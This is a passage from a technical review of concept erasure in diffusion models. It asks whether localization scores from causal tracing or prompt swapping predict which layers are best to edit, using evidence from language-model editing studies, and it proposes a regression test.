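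Setting a threshold for each layer separately left more nudity and barely improved quality. The 16 values had to be tuned by hand, so the search may have been poor. Still, a coarse grading that is the same for every concept may capture most of the benefit of treating layers differently. Reversing the grading, or giving the high threshold to six random layers, would show whether it matters that the deep group gets the high threshold.

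Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, found the opposite about depth. When they made weight changes of equal size in different layers, the changes in deeper layers harmed the images more. Their method, ErasePro, therefore starts in the text encoder and edits one layer after another, recomputing the concept's vectors after each edit. By the time it reaches the U-Net, those vectors are close to the replacement concept's, so cross-attention needs only a small change.

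The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues count depth from the start of the text encoder, so all 16 layers in HOSE are deep by their definition. The studies also used different disturbances, random noise in one and weight changes in the other. Both tests measure how much damage a layer tolerates, which helps set the edit strength but doesn't show where the concept is.

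In some newer models, no choice of layers is enough by itself. *Z-Erase* (2026) deals with single-stream diffusion transformers, which process text and image tokens with the same weights. Ordinary fine-tuning made these models' images collapse whichever layers it changed, so the method had to separate the effects on text and image before it could erase a concept safely.

### The comparisons so far

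The table lists the main studies in which researchers located, ranked or graded parts of a model and then edited them. The last column gives one way to make each comparison a better test of the layer choice.

| Study | Basis for the choice | Eraser | Compared with | Outcome | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, DiffQuickFix | Causal tracing | Closed-form edit of the text encoder | The 11 other self-attention layers | Only the located layer erased concepts | Targets suited to later layers |
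| Arad and colleagues | Trials on a validation set | Closed-form edit with a searched target | Other feed-forward layers | The best layer depended on the kind of edit | A layer located beforehand |
| Basu and colleagues, LocoEdit | Prompt swapping | Closed-form edit of cross-attention | All cross-attention layers | Located layers did better in some example pictures | Scores, random layers, matched strength |
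| Hintersdorf and colleagues | Neuron activity | Switching neurons off | Random neurons in the same layers | Only the located neurons stopped the copying | Styles and objects |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Attribution scores | Setting weights to zero | Other types of layer | Feed-forward layers gave the best result | Random weights of each type |
| Zarei and colleagues | Attention contribution | Fine-tuning | All blocks | Similar erasure, better retention | Five random blocks |
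| Lee and colleagues | Earlier causal tracing | Fine-tuning the first encoder block | Targets at other depths | Late targets preserved more | Training a different block |
| Xiahou and colleagues | Autoencoder features | Fine-tuning one block | Other erasers | Strongest erasure in three of four settings | The three other blocks |
| Li and colleagues | Activity with and without a prompt | Fine-tuning selected modules | STEREO's fixed set | Almost equal | The same training objective |
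| Cai and colleagues | Two gradient scores | One gradient step | A random layer, all layers | Far better than random, slightly better than all | Generated pictures, other kinds of concept |
| Xie and colleagues | Separability | Subtracting features during generation | Blocks found by trial | Trial found blocks that erased more | One fixed block for all concepts, matched strength |
| Wei and colleagues | Noise test and hand tuning | Closed-form edit of cross-attention | Uniform and per-layer thresholds | Better than halfway between the uniform settings | A uniform threshold with equal erasure |

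## Testing whether localization scores predict edit success

Each of these studies compared the layers that one method picked with a few alternatives. A more thorough test is to score every layer for many concepts, edit the layers one at a time, and check whether edits work best where the scores are highest. If they do, locating a concept before editing is worthwhile, unless the same few layers are best for every concept, in which case a fixed choice works just as well. So far, researchers have run this test only on language models.

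### Causal tracing and edits in GPT-J

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran this test on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used 652 facts from CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts that each come with a false answer, all of which GPT-J already answered correctly. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the correct answer is Spain, and the edit should make the model answer Sweden.

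They used causal tracing to score the layers, adding noise to the subject ("Autonomous University of Madrid") and restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers at one token. The score is the share of the lost probability that this brings back:

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability of the right answer. For a prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.47, their score would be about 0.51. For each layer, the researchers kept the highest score over all tokens.

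They then edited each fact at nine layers, from the first to the last, with four methods. ROME searches for a target vector and computes a change to one feed-forward matrix, much as Arad and colleagues later did in CLIP's text encoder. MEMIT spreads a similar change over five layers. Of the other two methods, one fine-tunes a single layer and the other fine-tunes five neighbouring layers. Edit success is the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible, so raising "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90 counts as a success of about 0.90.

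For fact $i$ and layer $l$, the full regression has the form

$$\text{success}_{i,l} = \beta_l + \gamma_l\, s_{i,l} + \varepsilon_{i,l}$$

The term $\beta_l$ depends only on the layer, $\gamma_l$ is the effect of the tracing score in that layer, and $\varepsilon_{i,l}$ is the unexplained remainder. The researchers fitted the regression with the layer alone and then with both the layer and the tracing score. They compared the two fits by $R^2$, the share of the variation in edit success that a regression explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

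For ROME, the layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.947, and adding the tracing score raised it to 0.948. At layer 6, where ROME makes its edits by default, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Tracing added little to predictions of ROME's success, even when the choice of layer left most of the variation unexplained. In the original test, ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the rest, and no score could add much. When the researchers measured success on paraphrased prompts instead, the layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing explained just another 2.4 percentage points.

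### Five kinds of edit

Replacing Spain with Sweden is a different task from restoring Spain, so Hase and colleagues repeated the regression for four other kinds of edit. The table gives the range of $R^2$ over the four editing methods and the largest gain from adding the tracing score.

| Edit | Aim | $R^2$, layer alone | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer likely | 0.677–0.947 | 0.002 |
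| Tracing reversal | Make the answer to the noised prompt likely | 0.067–0.751 | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer unlikely | 0.643–0.925 | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 0.383–0.905 | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make the right answer likely despite the noise | 0.345–0.697 | 0.032 |

Fact erasure is the closest to concept erasure, and there tracing added at most 0.3 percentage points.

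Fact forcing has little practical use. The researchers designed it to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, with the same noised subject as input and the same aim of recovering the right answer. Tracing helped most here, adding 3.2 points when they fine-tuned five layers and 2.7 when they fine-tuned one. The gain is statistically significant, but with thousands of edits even a tiny effect can reach significance. Even for fact forcing, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing scores.

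The result held in several variations, including a second dataset and a second model, GPT2-XL. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing scores were concentrated in a few layers, which should have been the easiest to edit by location. The researchers also set activations to zero in an intact run and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Zeroing tests whether the model depends on a layer, which restoring activations does not, but these scores didn't predict edit success either.

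Tracing may still have helped to find a good layer to use for every fact. ROME's default layer came from tracing results averaged over many facts, and editing there works well for most of them, including many that tracing locates in other layers. This is weak evidence for tracing, since ROME also worked at nearly every other layer tested. But averaged scores can suggest one layer to edit for all facts, even if the scores for a single fact don't help to choose a better one.

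### Random locations that work as well

A successful edit at a located layer can be misleading evidence that the location is correct. Wang and Veitch (2025) show this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. An existing method picks the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each head's output. This improved the model's answers far more than doing the same at 16 random heads, which looks like strong evidence for the location.

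The researchers then replaced the fixed vectors with trained edits to get the best result from each set of heads. Random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did almost as well as training the attention output matrices across the whole model. The original method used statistics of the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors, so those edits may have worked poorly at other heads.

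They also trained edits at 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the full training, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection. The choice of head still mattered, but the localization score didn't predict which heads would work. Hase and colleagues had found the same for layers.

A similar problem could affect the evidence from Stable Diffusion's text encoder. DiffQuickFix worked only in the layer that tracing had identified, but Arad and colleagues used better targets, and their edits worked in later layers.

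Localization might still help if it were accurate. To test this, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained two language models in a way that let them know where certain information was stored. The models first learned 90% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors with all weights trainable. They then learned the remaining 10% with only a random tenth of the rows of certain feed-forward matrices trainable.

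The researchers then tried to remove that 10% again, either by training the same rows or by training a different random tenth. They tracked forgetting and retention throughout training instead of comparing both versions after a fixed number of steps, which largely avoids having to match the strength of the two edits. They made 16 comparisons across four training objectives, two models and two measures. None showed a significant advantage for the correct rows (all p > 0.3). With only five random seeds per comparison, they could have missed a small advantage, but not one large enough to justify a compute-heavy search.

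Lee and colleagues also tested three existing localization methods on two models trained in the ordinary way. In both, training randomly chosen rows balanced forgetting and retention better than training the rows that any of the three methods selected.

### Cases where the location helped

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) report the result most favourable to localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They edited three language models to change which sport an athlete plays, and compared several ways of choosing the components to train, with random components and the whole model as controls. Most of the selections contained the same number of weights. Training the components chosen by causal tracing often worked no better than training the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues.

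The method that did help looks for the layers where the model first retrieves the fact. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and selected the feed-forward layers where the classifier's accuracy rose sharply. Later layers pass the retrieved fact on to the output, so an edit there could block one route to the answer but leave another open.

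When the edited facts were tested with multiple-choice questions, models edited at the retrieval layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. Retraining the models on half of the forgotten facts restored up to 63% of the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits at the retrieval layers. However, when the task was to relabel every athlete in one sport as a golfer, most choices of which components to edit performed about equally well.

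This is good evidence that some layers are better to edit than others. But for the sports facts, Guo and colleagues located the layers once per model, used them for all the athletes, and did not test whether a separate search for each athlete would have helped. In the terms used for image models, they found a better fixed choice of layers for one kind of knowledge.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also report a benefit from knowing where the data is stored. They trained language models on the personal data of invented people, divided into six groups. Each group's data could change only its own random 5% of the weights in the experiment, while ordinary text could change any weight. They then erased the data of three groups.

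SimNPO, an unlearning method that can change any weight, suppressed email addresses nearly as well as an "oracle" that trained only the weights assigned to the data to be erased. Yet SimNPO barely favoured those weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect targeting, it scored 0.515, while the oracle scored 0.915. So a model can stop producing information even if the edit largely misses the weights where training put it, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' findings.

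The difference appeared when the researchers retrained the edited models on other people's data and then prompted them 200 times for each erased address. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses, but for numerical data such as phone numbers it was no more resistant than SimNPO. The oracle also differs from the other methods in both its training objective and its choice of weights, and the main comparison lacks the control that Lee and colleagues used. Training a random set of weights with the oracle's objective would show how much the choice of weights contributes.

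Both favourable results concern information that comes back when the question changes or the model is retrained. Hase and colleagues measured success with the original prompt and its paraphrases. A localization score that fails to predict success on those prompts could still predict how well an edit resists attacks. That would be valuable for concept erasure, because attackers often recover objects and nudity from edited models.

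### The nearest evidence in diffusion models

None of the diffusion-model studies above reports a regression of edit success on localization scores. The nearest evidence is that the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net appear mostly non-causal in causal tracing, yet ESD-x and UCE erase concepts by editing those layers. Prompt swapping also identifies some of them as controlling styles and objects.

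Basu and colleagues applied tracing, prompt swapping and a closed-form edit to the same models, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Causal layers in the U-Net (tracing) | Prompt swapping | LocoEdit at the swapped layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Densely distributed | Finds a small window | Works |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Densely distributed | Finds a small window | Works |
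| Stable Diffusion XL | About 5% of layers | Finds a small window | Works |
| DeepFloyd IF | No strong causal layer | Finds a small window that varies with the prompt | Produces incoherent images |

Tracing is a poor guide to whether the edit will succeed in Stable Diffusion XL, and prompt swapping is a poor guide in DeepFloyd.

This evidence is suggestive, but four models are too few to establish a correlation between localization scores and edit success. The table also compares different models, whereas an editor has to choose between layers of one model. The erasure methods whose results contradict causal tracing edit all the cross-attention layers together, so their success can't be matched to the scores of individual layers.

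Basu and colleagues also did not edit the self-attention and residual layers that ranked highly in tracing, so we can't tell whether edits there would have worked better or worse than the successful edits to cross-attention. And because they pooled the tracing results by attribute, those results can't be matched to edits for individual painters.

The text encoder comes closer to a proper test, because Basu and colleagues both traced and edited all 12 of its self-attention layers. The first layer stands out in both tracing and editing. But tracing selected it for every attribute, so a rule of always editing the first layer would make the same predictions. In a regression that already included the layer, the tracing score would add almost no predictive power.

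### A regression test for diffusion models

A test like Hase and colleagues' could be run on image models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a good starting point because it has only 16 cross-attention layers and a closed-form edit is fast. An experimenter could choose 50 painters, 50 objects and 50 celebrities that the unedited model draws reliably, then score every layer for every concept by causal tracing and by swapping the prompt in that layer alone.

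The next step is to apply the same eraser to one layer at a time. As edits differ in strength, the experimenter should increase the strength at each layer until retention has fallen by a fixed amount, and measure erasure at that point. Lee and colleagues did this for language models by comparing forgetting where general performance had dropped to 95% of its original value. If a detector finds concept $c$ in a share $d_c$ of the pictures before the edit and $d_{c,l}$ after an edit to layer $l$, then erasure is

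$$E_{c,l} = 1 - \frac{d_{c,l}}{d_c}$$

For example, if Van Gogh's style appears in 80% of the pictures before the edit and 20% after it, erasure is 0.75. The regression is then

$$E_{c,l} = \beta_{k(c),l} + \gamma_l\, s_{c,l} + \varepsilon_{c,l}$$

where $s_{c,l}$ is the localization score and $k(c)$ is the kind of concept, such as style or object. The experimenter would fit it in three stages. The first uses only the layer, which corresponds to one fixed choice for all concepts. The second lets the effect of the layer depend on the kind of concept, which corresponds to locating style once and using the result for every painter. The third adds the score for the individual concept. Only an improvement at the third stage would justify a new search for each painter.

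Without the second stage, the benefit of localization could look larger than it is. Suppose edits to two layers give these erasure rates:

| Concept | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 60% | 90% | 8 |
| Monet | 55% | 85% | 8 |
| Snoopy | 80% | 50% | 6 |

Choosing the layer by localization score gives an average edit success of 85%, compared with 75% for always editing layer 8. But the simple rule "layer 8 for styles, layer 6 for objects" also achieves 85%, so the scores have no advantage over it on average.

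The experimenter should also compare these averages directly, using concepts that were not used to choose the fixed layers. $R^2$ measures how well the scores explain the results across all layers, but an editor only needs to know which layer is best.

The scale is manageable. Pairing 150 concepts with 16 layers gives 2,400 combinations. Generating 50 pictures for each combination at each of five strengths would take 600,000 pictures, about six times as many as Basu and colleagues needed for their tracing experiment in the U-Net.

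If the same prompts and the same CLIP model produced both the localization scores and the erasure results, shared errors could create a correlation, so the two measurements should use different prompts and detectors. Noise could also hide a real correlation, and computing each score twice with different random seeds would show how reliable it is. The experimenter could also run an equivalent of fact forcing, training one layer at a time to bring back Van Gogh's style when the prompt contains a garbled version of his name. If tracing scores didn't predict even how well this training works at each layer, the measurements might be too noisy to predict anything.

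Repeating the test with fine-tuning instead of a closed-form edit would extend it to the self-attention and residual layers that tracing ranks highly. Given the results of Guo and colleagues, the test should measure edit success under attacks as well as on ordinary prompts.

The benefit of searching separately for each concept may be hard to show on Stable Diffusion 1.5, since prompt swapping found the same layers for Van Gogh and Monet. PixArt-α would be a useful second model because the number of blocks needed to remove a style varies widely between painters, which leaves more variation for a concept's own score to predict.

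## Why the located layer may not be the best one to edit

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing scores were little help in predicting which layer of a language model to edit. Several explanations are possible, and they could all be true at once. Most of them could also apply to image models.

### A toy model of redundancy

Suppose three layers, A, B and D, determine how strongly Van Gogh's style appears in a picture, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). Each layer contributes a number, and the strength of the style is their sum, clipped to that range:

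$$s = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ A + B + D)\big)$$

When the prompt names Van Gogh, A contributes 1, B contributes 0.8 and D contributes nothing. When noise corrupts his name, as in causal tracing, none of the three contributes and the style is absent.

| Layer | Normal contribution | Strength after restoring only this layer | Strength after deleting only this layer | Contribution that erases the style |
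|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.8 |

Restoring A or B alone brings the style back, so tracing would mark both layers as causal. But deleting only one of them leaves the style at a strength of at least 0.8, so an experimenter has to delete both to remove the style.

Layer D never contributes to the style, but an edit that makes it contribute −1.8 erases the style completely, because this offsets what A and B contribute. Editing any other layer would also require lowering its contribution by 1.8, so in this model the tracing scores don't show which layer is easiest to edit.

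Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring clean activations in a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient, while inserting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. When either of two components is enough to produce the output, restoring them one at a time finds both, while corrupting them one at a time finds neither. When the output needs both, the results are reversed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that the necessity test systematically misses causes that can each produce the effect alone.

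Basu and colleagues inferred from such redundancy in Stable Diffusion 2.1 that an edit would have to change every U-Net layer that can restore the picture. The toy model shows that this holds for deletion but not for an edit that can override other layers.

Language models show a related effect. When researchers switch off one layer, later layers often make up part of the loss, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes as self-repair. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, that study found that the later layers recover about 70% of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that this is repair and argues that some components already oppose others in the intact model. For example, if component D contributed −0.3 whenever component A contributed 1, deleting A would also remove D's opposition, so the sum would fall by only 0.7 even though D was not acting as a backup.

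Swapping the prompt in two of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 16 cross-attention layers visibly weakens a style, which shows that the other layers can't fully replace those two. But the swap rarely removes the style completely, so the other layers probably supply some of it.

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) compared four selections of cross-attention layers, using its method, CEASE, to erase 100 celebrities one after another. Editing all the layers erased the celebrities best overall, with comparable retention. This result also fits redundancy, but a larger edit may simply be a stronger one.

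To test for redundancy, an experimenter could delete layers separately and then together. In the toy model, deleting A lowers the strength by 0.2 and deleting B doesn't lower it at all, but deleting both lowers it by 1. If deleting a group of layers together in a real model never lowered the strength by more than the sum of the separate deletions, redundancy could not explain why edits to single located layers fail to erase a concept.

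### Overriding a concept from another layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit to one layer could then override information that other layers have added. But they also note that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. It would therefore be surprising if new information could enter at almost any depth.

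*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers a mechanism. Suppose a layer of a language model computes two numbers. The first is 1 for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and −1 for a prompt about the Colosseum, but it doesn't affect the output of the next matrix. The second would make the model answer "Paris" if it were 1, but it is 0 for both prompts. The layer therefore doesn't affect whether the model answers "Paris" or "Rome".

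Now an experimenter takes the Colosseum activation, $(-1, 0)$, and replaces only its component along the diagonal with the corresponding component from the Eiffel Tower run:

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1 and the model outputs "Paris". The intervention worked by opening a path that the model doesn't use for either prompt, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. They show that a ROME-style change to a weight matrix can have approximately the same effect, whether or not the layer stores the fact. They suggest that this explains the results of Hase and colleagues.

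DiffQuickFix makes the same kind of change when it erases a single concept. Overriding can work only in a layer that receives the name "Van Gogh", though that layer need not have contributed to the style. A layer that can't distinguish "Van Gogh" from "Monet" would change both painters' pictures in the same way.

Two findings support the idea of overriding. Wang and Veitch's trained edits often worked as well at random attention heads as at selected ones, and Arad and colleagues successfully edited feed-forward layers that tracing had not marked as causal. An experimenter could test the idea by training the best possible edit at every layer, allowing the same size of change in each. If edits succeeded only at the located layers, overriding could not explain why localization scores predict so little about where edits work.

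### Activations and weights

Tracing copies activations that the model computes anew for each prompt, while an edit changes the weights it uses for all prompts. Nguyen and colleagues give this difference as a reason for scoring weights directly. A layer that carries a lot of information about Van Gogh may also process information about other painters, houses and people.

In the toy model, suppose that lowering a layer's contribution by 1 reduces retention by 10 points at A, 6 at B and 2 at D. Erasing the style then reduces retention by 18 points at A, 10.8 at B and 3.6 at D. D is the best layer to edit, although tracing would rank it last.

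A possible example comes from Lee and colleagues, who used DiffQuickFix to erase nudity by editing the text-encoder layer that tracing had identified. On 931 prompts with sexual content, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273. They link this to nudity being more abstract than a style or an object. Training the first block towards random vectors did even more damage, which they attribute to broadly shared features in early layers. DiffQuickFix did much less harm when it erased styles and objects, so the damage seems to depend on the concept as well as the layer.

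Wei and colleagues describe a similar division in the U-Net, citing earlier interpretability research that associates shallow layers with textures and edges, which almost every picture needs, and deeper layers with particular concepts. Xiahou and colleagues found that the problem also occurs within a layer, where edits to located neurons often affect unrelated content. According to an overview by Li and colleagues, some newer methods, such as ActErase and PURE, look for patterns or directions in the activations instead of choosing components.

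Moving the edit to an earlier layer that feeds the located one may not help either. Mueller points out that even if A affects B and B affects C, A may not affect C. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early layer can affect a later layer that matters for the style without affecting the style.

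The formula for a closed-form edit could be used to test whether shared weights are the problem. The edit changes the output for another input $x$ in proportion to $k^T x$, the overlap between $x$ and the erased concept's key. In the text encoder, these inputs differ from layer to layer, so an experimenter could calculate each layer's overlaps before editing. If editing layers with more overlap did no more damage at equal erasure, the shared-weights explanation would lose much of its support. The test is less useful in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, because every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors and so has the same overlap.

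### The fit between editor and layer

A closed-form edit needs a linear layer, but many of the U-Net layers that tracing ranks highly aren't linear. DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit also work best when one token's vector contains most of the concept, which probably isn't the case in DeepFloyd's text encoder. Fine-tuning doesn't require either condition, so the best layer to fine-tune may differ from the best layer for a closed-form edit.

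Wang and Veitch's experiment shows how much the editing method can matter. The selected heads no longer stood out once the researchers replaced the fixed vectors with trained edits. They suggest that the fixed vectors may have been very noisy at heads that barely distinguish true answers from false ones.

This explanation predicts that the ranking of layers changes with the editor. An experimenter could test this by applying a closed-form edit and, separately, fine-tuning to each of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 16 cross-attention layers, with strengths set so that both do equal damage to other concepts. If the layers ranked in the same order under both editors, a poor fit between editor and layer would not explain much.

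### What localization scores leave out

Localization scores usually measure whether a concept appears when the prompt names it. Erasure also has to preserve other concepts and suppress the target when the prompt doesn't name it. After edits that target "Van Gogh", the prompt "Starry Night painting" can still produce his painting. The layer that controls the response to a painter's name may not control the response to the title of one of his works.

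When Cai and colleagues chose a layer of CLIP to edit by importance alone, without considering retention, the edit damaged other knowledge more than an edit to a random layer did.

A localization score may also predict an edit's success only on the kind of output used to compute the score. Wang and Veitch selected heads in a language model using fixed true and false answers. These heads had a slight advantage over random heads on multiple-choice questions, where the model scores fixed answers, but not on answers the model wrote itself.

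The adaptation of LocoEdit in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* is an extreme case. LocoEdit's usual search doesn't apply directly to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, because their text vectors change from block to block. The researchers instead zeroed the keys and values in three neighbouring attention layers at a time and measured how far the CLIP score fell on 100 random COCO captions. They selected layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX.

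This procedure finds layers that the model needs to follow captions in general, without using the concept to be erased. It may select the layers where an edit does the most harm to everything else. Its result for FLUX also conflicts with the prompt-swapping experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which swapping the text in the first 19 blocks changed neither the object nor its colour. A poor result for this version of LocoEdit would therefore be weak evidence against locating a concept before editing.

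Adding retention to the score is difficult because an internal measure of it may not match the quality of the pictures. The CEASE study measured how much successive edits interfered with the value projections. On ordinary captions, UCE ended with slightly less interference than CEASE, yet its pictures were far worse. An experimenter would therefore have to check any internal measure of retention against generated pictures. Suppose a score passed this check and also covered indirect prompts. If it led to no better edits than the usual scores, the mismatch of aims would not be an important cause.

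### Locations averaged over many prompts

LocoGen chooses the window with the lowest average CLIP score over a set of prompts. If the prompts cover several painters, that window may not be the best one for each painter. Suppose that swapping the prompt at layer 6 lowers the score by 0.02 for nine painters and 0.01 for Picasso, while swapping it at layer 8 lowers it by 0.01 for the nine and 0.05 for Picasso. The average drop is 0.019 at layer 6 and 0.014 at layer 8, so the search selects layer 6, although layer 8 has five times the effect on Picasso.

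Concepts seem to differ in this way in some models. In DeepFloyd, the located layers varied with the prompt, and in PixArt-α, the number of blocks needed to remove a style varied between painters. Xie and colleagues plotted how often each concept still appeared in generated videos after edits at different depths. The curves were V-shaped, with the lowest point at a different depth for each concept, though uneven edit strength may explain part of the pattern.

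Tracing and prompt swapping can also miss a layer that matters only briefly, because they intervene at every denoising step and so average over time. Li and colleagues describe two methods that target particular steps. NeurErase switches off neurons only during the early steps, and SDErasure selects the steps that matter most for the concept.

The GPT-J results count against averaging as a general explanation. Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits, and some of these facts were in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. If averaging had been the main problem, each fact's own tracing scores should have led to better edits, but they didn't.

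Averaging may even help when scores for single prompts are unreliable. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that tracing with random noise is very sensitive to the noise level, and that a model can still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than in the original language-model study. A fair test would locate each painter's layers with one set of prompts and measure erasure with another. If editing those layers worked no better than editing the pooled location, the explanation would be wrong for that model.

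### What localization can still contribute

Localization can still shorten the search even if the highest-ranked layer isn't the best one to edit. If fine-tuning one layer takes half an hour, trying all 70 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion XL takes 35 hours, while trying a shortlist of five takes two and a half hours. A shortlist saves much less time with a closed-form edit, where most of the time goes into generating and judging the images.

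A shortlist can also limit side effects by leaving most of the model unchanged, as in the edits to five blocks of PixArt-α, but editing five randomly chosen blocks might have worked just as well.

Localization may be most useful for making an erasure hard to undo. In the toy model, setting D to −1.8 hides the style while A and B still carry it. If a prompt such as "Starry Night painting" activates A and B but not D, the style returns at full strength. Deleting the contributions of both A and B prevents this. So even if tracing is a poor way to choose a single layer, it could help identify all the layers an edit has to address.

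Guo and colleagues' experiments on language models support using localization to choose layers, since facts edited at the layers that retrieve them were harder to recover by retraining. The evidence on memorized pictures is less encouraging. Pruning a few weights found by localization often left the pictures recoverable, and Kowalczuk and colleagues removed them more reliably by fine-tuning the whole U-Net.

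Combining tests would produce a better list of layers to edit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that restoring a component brings a behaviour back, that deleting it destroys the behaviour, and that the effect holds for new examples. When layers are redundant, the deletion test has to remove the whole group, because deleting them one at a time would make each look unimportant.
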